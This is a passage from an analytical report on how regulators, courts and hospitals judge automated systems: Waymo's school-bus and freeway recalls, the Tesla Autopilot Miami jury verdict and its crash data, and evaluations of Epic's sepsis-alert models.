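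The fact that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year had passed since then. A majority of incidents could fall in the longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped. Still, an effective remedy should have left very few. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, compared with the five that Austin had added by mid-January. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

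Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The Austin district's cameras had been catching 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 30 citations in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. If the company's statement is complete and the cameras were working, its cars in Austin now commit far fewer violations around school buses.

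The statement means less where buses have no cameras, because a driver there can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. It is also compatible with NHTSA's concern, since the November update may have been inadequate and a later change may have worked. In that case, Waymo's cars kept passing buses illegally for about four months after the company said it had fixed the problem.

### Freeway work zones

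On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracks planned closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

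Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June for 3,871 vehicles, attributes these events to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. In an amended filing of 2 July, Waymo described software that recognises the zones better, gives them higher priority among hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

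It lasted about 19 weeks. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo stopped paid freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

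The DMV had only recently gained this power. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. It can now limit the number of cars, their hours, the area or the type of road. Under the old rules, it could have forced Waymo off the freeways only by taking it off every street in California.

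Waymo must submit data showing how it has dealt with the deficiencies before it can return to California freeways. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, and neither it nor Waymo had announced a return by early December 2026.

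### Software recalls as a corrective tool

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect, which it must remedy. With ordinary cars, the hard part is getting owners to bring them in. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update every car in under two weeks, so its recalls reach all the affected vehicles. Waymo often issues the recall after making the repair. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains, six months after releasing the relevant update.

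The main benefit of such a recall is the public record. Waymo had to state the cause, the software versions, the dates and the reasons for its decision. Unlike Waymo's safety hub, the filings also identify the Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board as the bodies that order restrictions and recalls, but they do not name the members.

The record contains much less evidence on whether a remedy works. In the school bus filing, Waymo says it deployed the update "following successful validation" but gives no test results. NHTSA opened its query into the remedy almost a year after the rollout, although Austin had been reporting new violations since January.

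Restricting where the cars drive is cruder than a software fix, but it works before anyone understands the cause of a problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026 while it looked for a fix. In a separate recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. But in Austin it refused to stop operating during school bus hours. One argument for refusing is that its passengers might have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses. But Waymo could perhaps have avoided streets with bus stops at those times, which would have reduced service far less than stopping for eight hours.

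The two regulators also place the burden of proof differently. Waymo's cars can keep driving near school buses while NHTSA determines whether the remedy was adequate, but California's order keeps them off freeways until Waymo shows that its correction works. California's approach protects the public better if the correction is inadequate, though it keeps the cars off freeways longer than necessary if the correction works.

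### Measuring violations that cause no crash

The federal crash reporting order covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone triggers no report. NHTSA learned about the Atlanta school bus incident from the media. By contrast, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo's published benchmark covers only surface streets, so even collisions in freeway work zones could not be compared with a matching human crash rate.

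Waymo tends to answer questions about school buses with its injury record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make streets safer overall, but it could not reveal this defect. If one illegal pass in 5,000 injured a child, fifty passes would cause 0.01 injuries on average, too few to detect among Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The expected harm is small, but it would grow with the fleet, the victims would be children, and stopping for a bus delays a trip only briefly.

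A better measure is the number of violations divided by the number of times a car met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for both numbers in December 2025, including encounters per vehicle, but the answers are not public. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 3,000 encounters a week involve a stopped bus, ten weeks without a violation would show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A regulator could therefore check a new release within one school term, whereas measuring the fatality rate takes years.

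The same measure for human drivers would provide a benchmark. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week, or 0.8% of the total. Whether they were more likely than other vehicles to pass illegally depends on their share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If that share was one in 500, they were about four times as likely, but if it was one in 50, they were less than half as likely. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the company did not publish the comparison.

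| | School buses | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Passing while the stop arm is out | Entering a closed lane |
| Exposure | Stopped buses met | Active closures met |
| Outside record | Cameras on the buses | Closure schedules and crews' reports |
| Severity | Speed, and whether a child was in the road | Speed, and distance from workers |

The outside record matters because a car's own logs are least reliable when its software fails. A Waymo that does not recognise a stopped bus may log neither a violation nor an encounter. Bus cameras would catch the violation, but they are designed to record violations, so they do not count the vehicles that stop. A sound measure would match the car's logs with the bus camera records and report results separately for each software version.

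It would also have to allow for failures that come in groups. Waymo's cars made at least 16 incursions on just four dates, though the company called its freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same arrangement of cones. A confidence interval that treats those 16 incursions as independent would therefore be too narrow. A fleet could also go months without a failure until a road crew set out its cones in an unfamiliar way.

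California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, but not when a car illegally passes a school bus. A police officer who sees the violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty.

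## Tesla Autopilot: a fatal crash with a driver in charge

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it steers the car and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and remains legally responsible for the driving. Unlike a crash involving a driverless Waymo, where there is no driver to blame, an Autopilot crash may be the fault of the driver who should have been supervising, the company that designed the system, or both.

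In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33% at fault for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22. It awarded $243 million against Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from home. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph off the highway, so McGee used the accelerator to reach 62 mph. A dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering itself. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

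The road ended at a T-junction. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the evidence before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor.

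Whether the car could have prevented the crash depends on when it detected the Tahoe. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe a video shown to the jury in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover that distance in under two seconds. An immediate emergency stop might just have prevented the crash, but an alarm would have come too late for most drivers. Before the trial, the plaintiffs had said the radar picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. An alarm at that distance would have given McGee almost four seconds, probably enough to look up and stop. McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away.

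### The case against the driver and the case against Tesla

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that he had overridden the car's safety features and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the result. Tesla had warned drivers in the manual and on the screen each time they switched on automatic steering. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it.

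The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective because it lacked three features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them as geofencing to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The plaintiffs also said Tesla had oversold the system. One Tesla video stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

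The overselling argument had the weakest link to this crash. There was no evidence that McGee saw that video, and he did not think statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched other videos about the car's features, and he believed it would stop for a parked car. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. In a large fleet, that share could mean many thousands of people.

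The geofencing argument was stronger. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. The 45 mph limit shows the car could already distinguish these roads, so Tesla could presumably have used the same information to switch off the feature. That would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone, though he might have been slower to reach for it in a car that wasn't steering itself.

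McGee's record of inattention was the best evidence against Tesla. If a driver ignores too many warnings, Autopilot registers a "strikeout" and stops the driver from using it. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

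Who could have prevented the crash depends on how far back one looks. Both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent it in the last five seconds. But over the previous three months, Tesla had the records to identify him as a dangerous supervisor and could have changed the software to suspend him.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the case also differed from earlier ones because the victims were third parties. Benavides Leon and Angulo had never accepted Tesla's warnings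 or chosen to rely on its software.

### From 33% to $243 million

The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury found both a defect in the car and McGee's negligence to be legal causes of the harm. The jury then divided 100% of the fault between Tesla and McGee, although McGee was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs. Jurors have no formula for weighing a driver's few seconds of inattention against years of design decisions, and another jury could reasonably have divided the fault differently.

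The jury valued the loss of Benavides Leon at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million, or $129 million in total, so each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla added $1.29 million to what it owes. Tesla owes 33% of each amount, $19.47 million for the loss and $23.1 million for the injuries, or $42.57 million in total.

The remaining $86.43 million is McGee's share, and the plaintiffs cannot collect it from Tesla. Few drivers could pay that much. If his settlement was smaller, the victims do not receive the difference. Shifting fault from a large company to an individual user therefore reduces what the company pays and probably what the victims receive.

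The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. It imposed these on Tesla alone, so McGee's 67% share of the fault did not reduce them. They make up 82% of the damages Tesla owes. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

### The missing crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla packs its camera images and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and uploads it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and its planned path. McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within moments of the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

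The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla said it had found some video and logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Earlier, about two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator had taken the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted.

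The Highway Patrol kept the computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in 2024 and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Working from a forensic copy, he found the key data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up and asked Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, but she refused. She found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy evidence (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. In October 2025, a Florida state judge found wilful or deliberate violations by Tesla in a different fatal-crash lawsuit.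 That dispute concerned documents about vehicle testing (Bolado, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, 2025).

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and told the jury that the snapshot helped its defence because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. That may be true, but the snapshot mattered more to the plaintiffs. Without it, the clearest account of the crash would have been McGee's confession, which implicated only him. The snapshot showed the jury that the car had detected the people and the Tahoe and had planned a path straight through them.

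The plaintiffs got this evidence because the police had kept the parts for five years and the plaintiffs' lawyers found a specialist with rare expertise. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened, but an injured pedestrian has no say over the car.

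The federal crash reports described earlier are a poor substitute because the company fills them in. A better rule would require a carmaker to give police a copy of the snapshot after any serious crash. The car already uploads the file, so the extra cost should be small. The rule would also need to protect the privacy of people in the footage.

### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to grant Tesla judgment or a new trial or, failing that, to eliminate the punitive damages or reduce them to three times "net" compensation, as quoted in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

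The word "net" is worth about $72 million. Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation in many cases. The award of $200 million is only 1.6 times the full $129 million, but 4.7 times Tesla's own share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages here to no more than that share. These are the main possible results, in millions of dollars, if the compensation figures stay the same:

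| Result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla may have a good chance of getting the punitive damages removed. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, explains in its brief that punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards. Bloom, who heard all the evidence, nevertheless ruled that it "more than supported" the jury's findings.

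The three states argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument about the whole verdict, saying that a company may add no safety features if adding one exposes it to liability for leaving out others. This is a serious concern for automatic braking, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. But it is a much less convincing defence of letting a driver with 23 strikeouts continue, because suspending him would not have affected attentive drivers.

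Juries are unlikely to hear many more of these cases if Tesla can settle them. In September 2026, the company settled a lawsuit over the death of a Model S driver whose car hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that the terms are confidential. The family may have received fair compensation, but the public gets no record like the one the Miami trial produced.

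### Drivers' attention and the 2023 recall

Federal investigators had warned about driver inattention before McGee bought his car. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. Tesla was one of six manufacturers that were sent the recommendations, and it did not respond. The board's chairman also acknowledged that drivers can become complacent because an automated system seems reliable.

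NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2017. Bloom's pre-trial order quotes the agency's conclusion that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that it did a lot of the driving but too little to check that the driver was paying attention. Drivers in the crashes NHTSA studied often braked or steered late, or not at all, and this was true across all versions of Tesla's hardware. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

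Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, said the remedy would "probably" have prevented McGee's crash, because Autopilot would probably have suspended his access that day. Tesla still did not restrict the system to the roads it was designed for.

There is little evidence on whether the recall helped. NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes after the recall. The recall therefore did not completely solve the problem, but judging whether crashes became rarer would require Autopilot's mileage and its earlier crash rate. It would also help to know how many drivers were suspended from using the system and what they did when they got it back. Tesla is the obvious source for all of this information.

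Better monitoring of drivers' attention would not prevent every crash. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. McGee never pressed his accelerator beyond 20%, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged, so the case for blaming the driver alone is stronger in Texas. But the finding shows only who controlled the car's speed, not why the driver pressed the pedal. If the driver mistook it for the brake, the most useful safeguard might be software that blocks full acceleration when there is a wall ahead.

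### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has long published a Vehicle Safety Report that, according to the plaintiffs, "purported to show" that its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without. In the report, Tesla compares miles driven per crash with Autopilot on, with it off, and for a national average. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. This rule is sensible because it would include McGee's crash, even though Autopilot had shut off 1.65 seconds earlier.

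The main criticism is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that Teslas crash 0.2 times per million miles on freeways and once per million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. Suppose also that freeways make up 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles. The overall rates would then be 0.28 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 0.76 without it. Autopilot would appear to prevent 63% of crashes even though it prevented none.

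The national average is an even worse benchmark. It includes older cars with fewer safety features, and it counts police-reported crashes, many too minor to set off an airbag. Tesla has generally counted only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed.

A fair comparison would use the same drivers in the same cars on the same types of road, with Autopilot on and off. Even that comparison would measure the driver and the software together, because crashes that an alert driver prevents are not counted. It therefore could not support Musk's claim, made two days before McGee's crash, that human intervention would soon make Autopilot less safe.

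Average crash rates also don't show how often drivers with many strikeouts crash, and those drivers matter most here. Tesla could publish crash rates by number of strikeouts, with Autopilot on and off. If drivers with many strikeouts crash much more often with it on, the company should suspend their access to Autopilot sooner.

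## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. Its early signs resemble those of many other conditions, so American hospitals use software that scans patients' records and warns staff when a patient may be developing it. The most widely used models come from Epic Systems, which also supplies the record software. As with Autopilot, a person has to act on the warning, and staff who get too many false alarms learn to ignore the warnings.

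*Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, which work better when started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour of delay. If that is a relative increase, treating every patient three hours sooner would cut a death rate of 10% to about 8.9%. An alert can provide this benefit only to patients who would otherwise have been treated late.

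### How a record becomes an alarm

Epic's current model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of decision trees with 66 inputs from the patient's record, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

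Each health system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score exceeds it, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluation. A lower threshold catches more cases but also interrupts staff more often about patients who don't have sepsis.

### The 2021 test of Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on records of 38,455 stays at its own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

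The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, about seven for each case caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one the alert could have helped.

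Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses and reduce false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 67% already missed.

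The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is of little use as a warning. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the first model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluation counted only scores from before treatment.

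Before the researchers published, nurses at the University of Michigan had reported that there were too many alerts, so the university paused them in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the pandemic's different mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

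### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better model produces mostly false alarms, because few patients have sepsis. The number of false alarms per true case depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of patients who develop sepsis, sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of all other patients whom it leaves alone:

false alarms per true case = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence)

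Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Prevalence was 3.3%, sensitivity 62% and specificity 87.6%. The middle row of this table uses those figures, and the other rows change only the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Sepsis cases flagged per 1,000 stays | False alarms per 1,000 stays | False alarms per true case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
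| 1% | 6 | 123 | 20 |
| 3.3% | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| 10% | 62 | 112 | 2 |

Restricting alerts to high-risk patients does not necessarily make a flagged patient more likely to have sepsis, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups. Among Tufts patients over 69, prevalence was 7%, about twice the average, yet flagged patients were no more likely to have sepsis than flagged patients overall. Many older patients have abnormal readings for other reasons, and specificity in this group fell to 67.8%.

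The ratio also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. When they count patients, they typically compare each sepsis patient's highest score before onset with each other patient's highest score. But staff see alerts one at a time, without knowing which score will be the highest. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. By that measure, there were 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

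Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours cut the AUC further, to 0.53. The researchers think that muting after early false alarms silenced later alerts, closer to when the patient developed sepsis.

### Epic's second model

Epic released the second model in 2022. It trained this version to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first model.

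Wong and colleagues tested both models on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had retrained the second model. The second model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the second model raised three to seven false alarms per true case, and the first raised six to thirteen. The improvement is large and held at all four systems, so organisations that still use the first model have a strong reason to switch.

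The same study shows why a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's settings. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The model did worse at the two systems whose data came only from large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and often develop sepsis later in their stay.

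Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, and the study excluded them. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second model silently at Mass General Brigham's nine Boston-area hospitals before deciding whether to use it. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89. The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms caught 82% of cases, typically 3.4 hours before patients met the definition of sepsis. It also flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11.4% of those alarms were correct. Under a stricter definition that public health officials use, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment, only 5.9% were correct. At every threshold, at least half of the alarms were false.

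The second model depends less on doctors' suspicions. At the four systems, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

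### Whether fewer patients die

Neither study tested whether the alerts save lives. The best-known evidence on deaths comes from systems that university researchers developed, including TREWS at Johns Hopkins and COMPOSER at the University of California San Diego.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments introduced the prediction model COMPOSER in December 2022. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month and decided each time whether to call a doctor. COMPOSER produced few false alarms compared with similar systems, partly because it labels a patient "indeterminate" when the data look unlike its training examples.

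After COMPOSER was launched, 9.5% of 1,152 sepsis patients died in hospital. The researchers estimated from earlier trends that 11.4% would have died without it, or 22 more deaths over five months. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the projection that the rate would otherwise have risen. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

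The size of the effect is also hard to explain. At 4% per hour, a 17% relative reduction in deaths would require treating every patient almost five hours sooner. Yet the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose only from 82.8% to 84.6%. More patients also received enough fluids, which may have helped, but some of the apparent benefit probably has another cause.

The lower death rate could partly reflect a change in who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose 114 of 1,000 sepsis patients die. If an alert then prompts doctors to test and treat 200 patients with milder cases who would have survived anyway, the death rate drops from 11.4% to 9.5% without saving anyone. At San Diego, the number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 afterwards. Extra mild cases on that scale could account for about half of the estimated benefit. However, the patients' average severity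 did not change, and the rise may be seasonal, because the later period covered mainly winter months, when more people have infections.

Dutta and colleagues raise the same concern about a before-and-after study of Epic's model. The study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but it identified patients by billing codes, and hospital staff may have recorded more of the mild cases during a campaign about sepsis.

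The TREWS study compared patients by how clinicians responded to an alert. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to Boussina and colleagues, mortality was significantly lower when a clinician confirmed the alert. But clinicians may confirm alerts quickly for patients with obvious sepsis and hesitate over those with several serious illnesses, who are more likely to die regardless of treatment. A quick response may also mean that the ward had enough staff that day. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison could understate any benefit of responding quickly. The researchers can adjust for illnesses in the record, but not for signs that a nurse notices and doesn't record.

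### Randomised trials

Random assignment avoids these problems, but few trials have used it. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found 36 studies of sepsis alerts up to 2021, only six of them randomised. Its estimate of 29% fewer deaths relies partly on the non-randomised studies, so it may share their biases.

The largest trial, SCREEN, covered 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. It tested a simple rule that raises an alert when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The software ran on every ward but at first hid its alerts. It then began showing them to staff in one group of wards after another, in random order.

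Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. The adjustment matters because wards introduced the alerts as the COVID-19 pandemic was spreading, and 11.8% of the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the other group. A benefit is plausible, but that conclusion depends on whether the statistical model accounted for the pandemic correctly. Patients in the alert group also had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of a gut infection that antibiotics can cause.

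A smaller American trial had encouraging results for Epic's much-criticised first model. It randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care in which the model's warning appeared in the patient's record and a pharmacist was automatically notified. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that patients in the group with warnings typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5). A mediocre model may therefore be useful if its alert reaches someone who can speed up treatment. In a Thai trial covered by the same review, a model with an AUC of 0.93 sped up antibiotics by only four minutes, but patients there already got them after a median of 50 minutes.

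Few hospitals could run a large enough trial alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, a trial would need about 8,100 sepsis patients. The two San Diego departments would take nearly three years to see that many, but forty hospitals of similar size could do it in under two months. Epic is well placed to organise a joint trial because hundreds of hospitals use its second model.

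### When treatment hides the outcome

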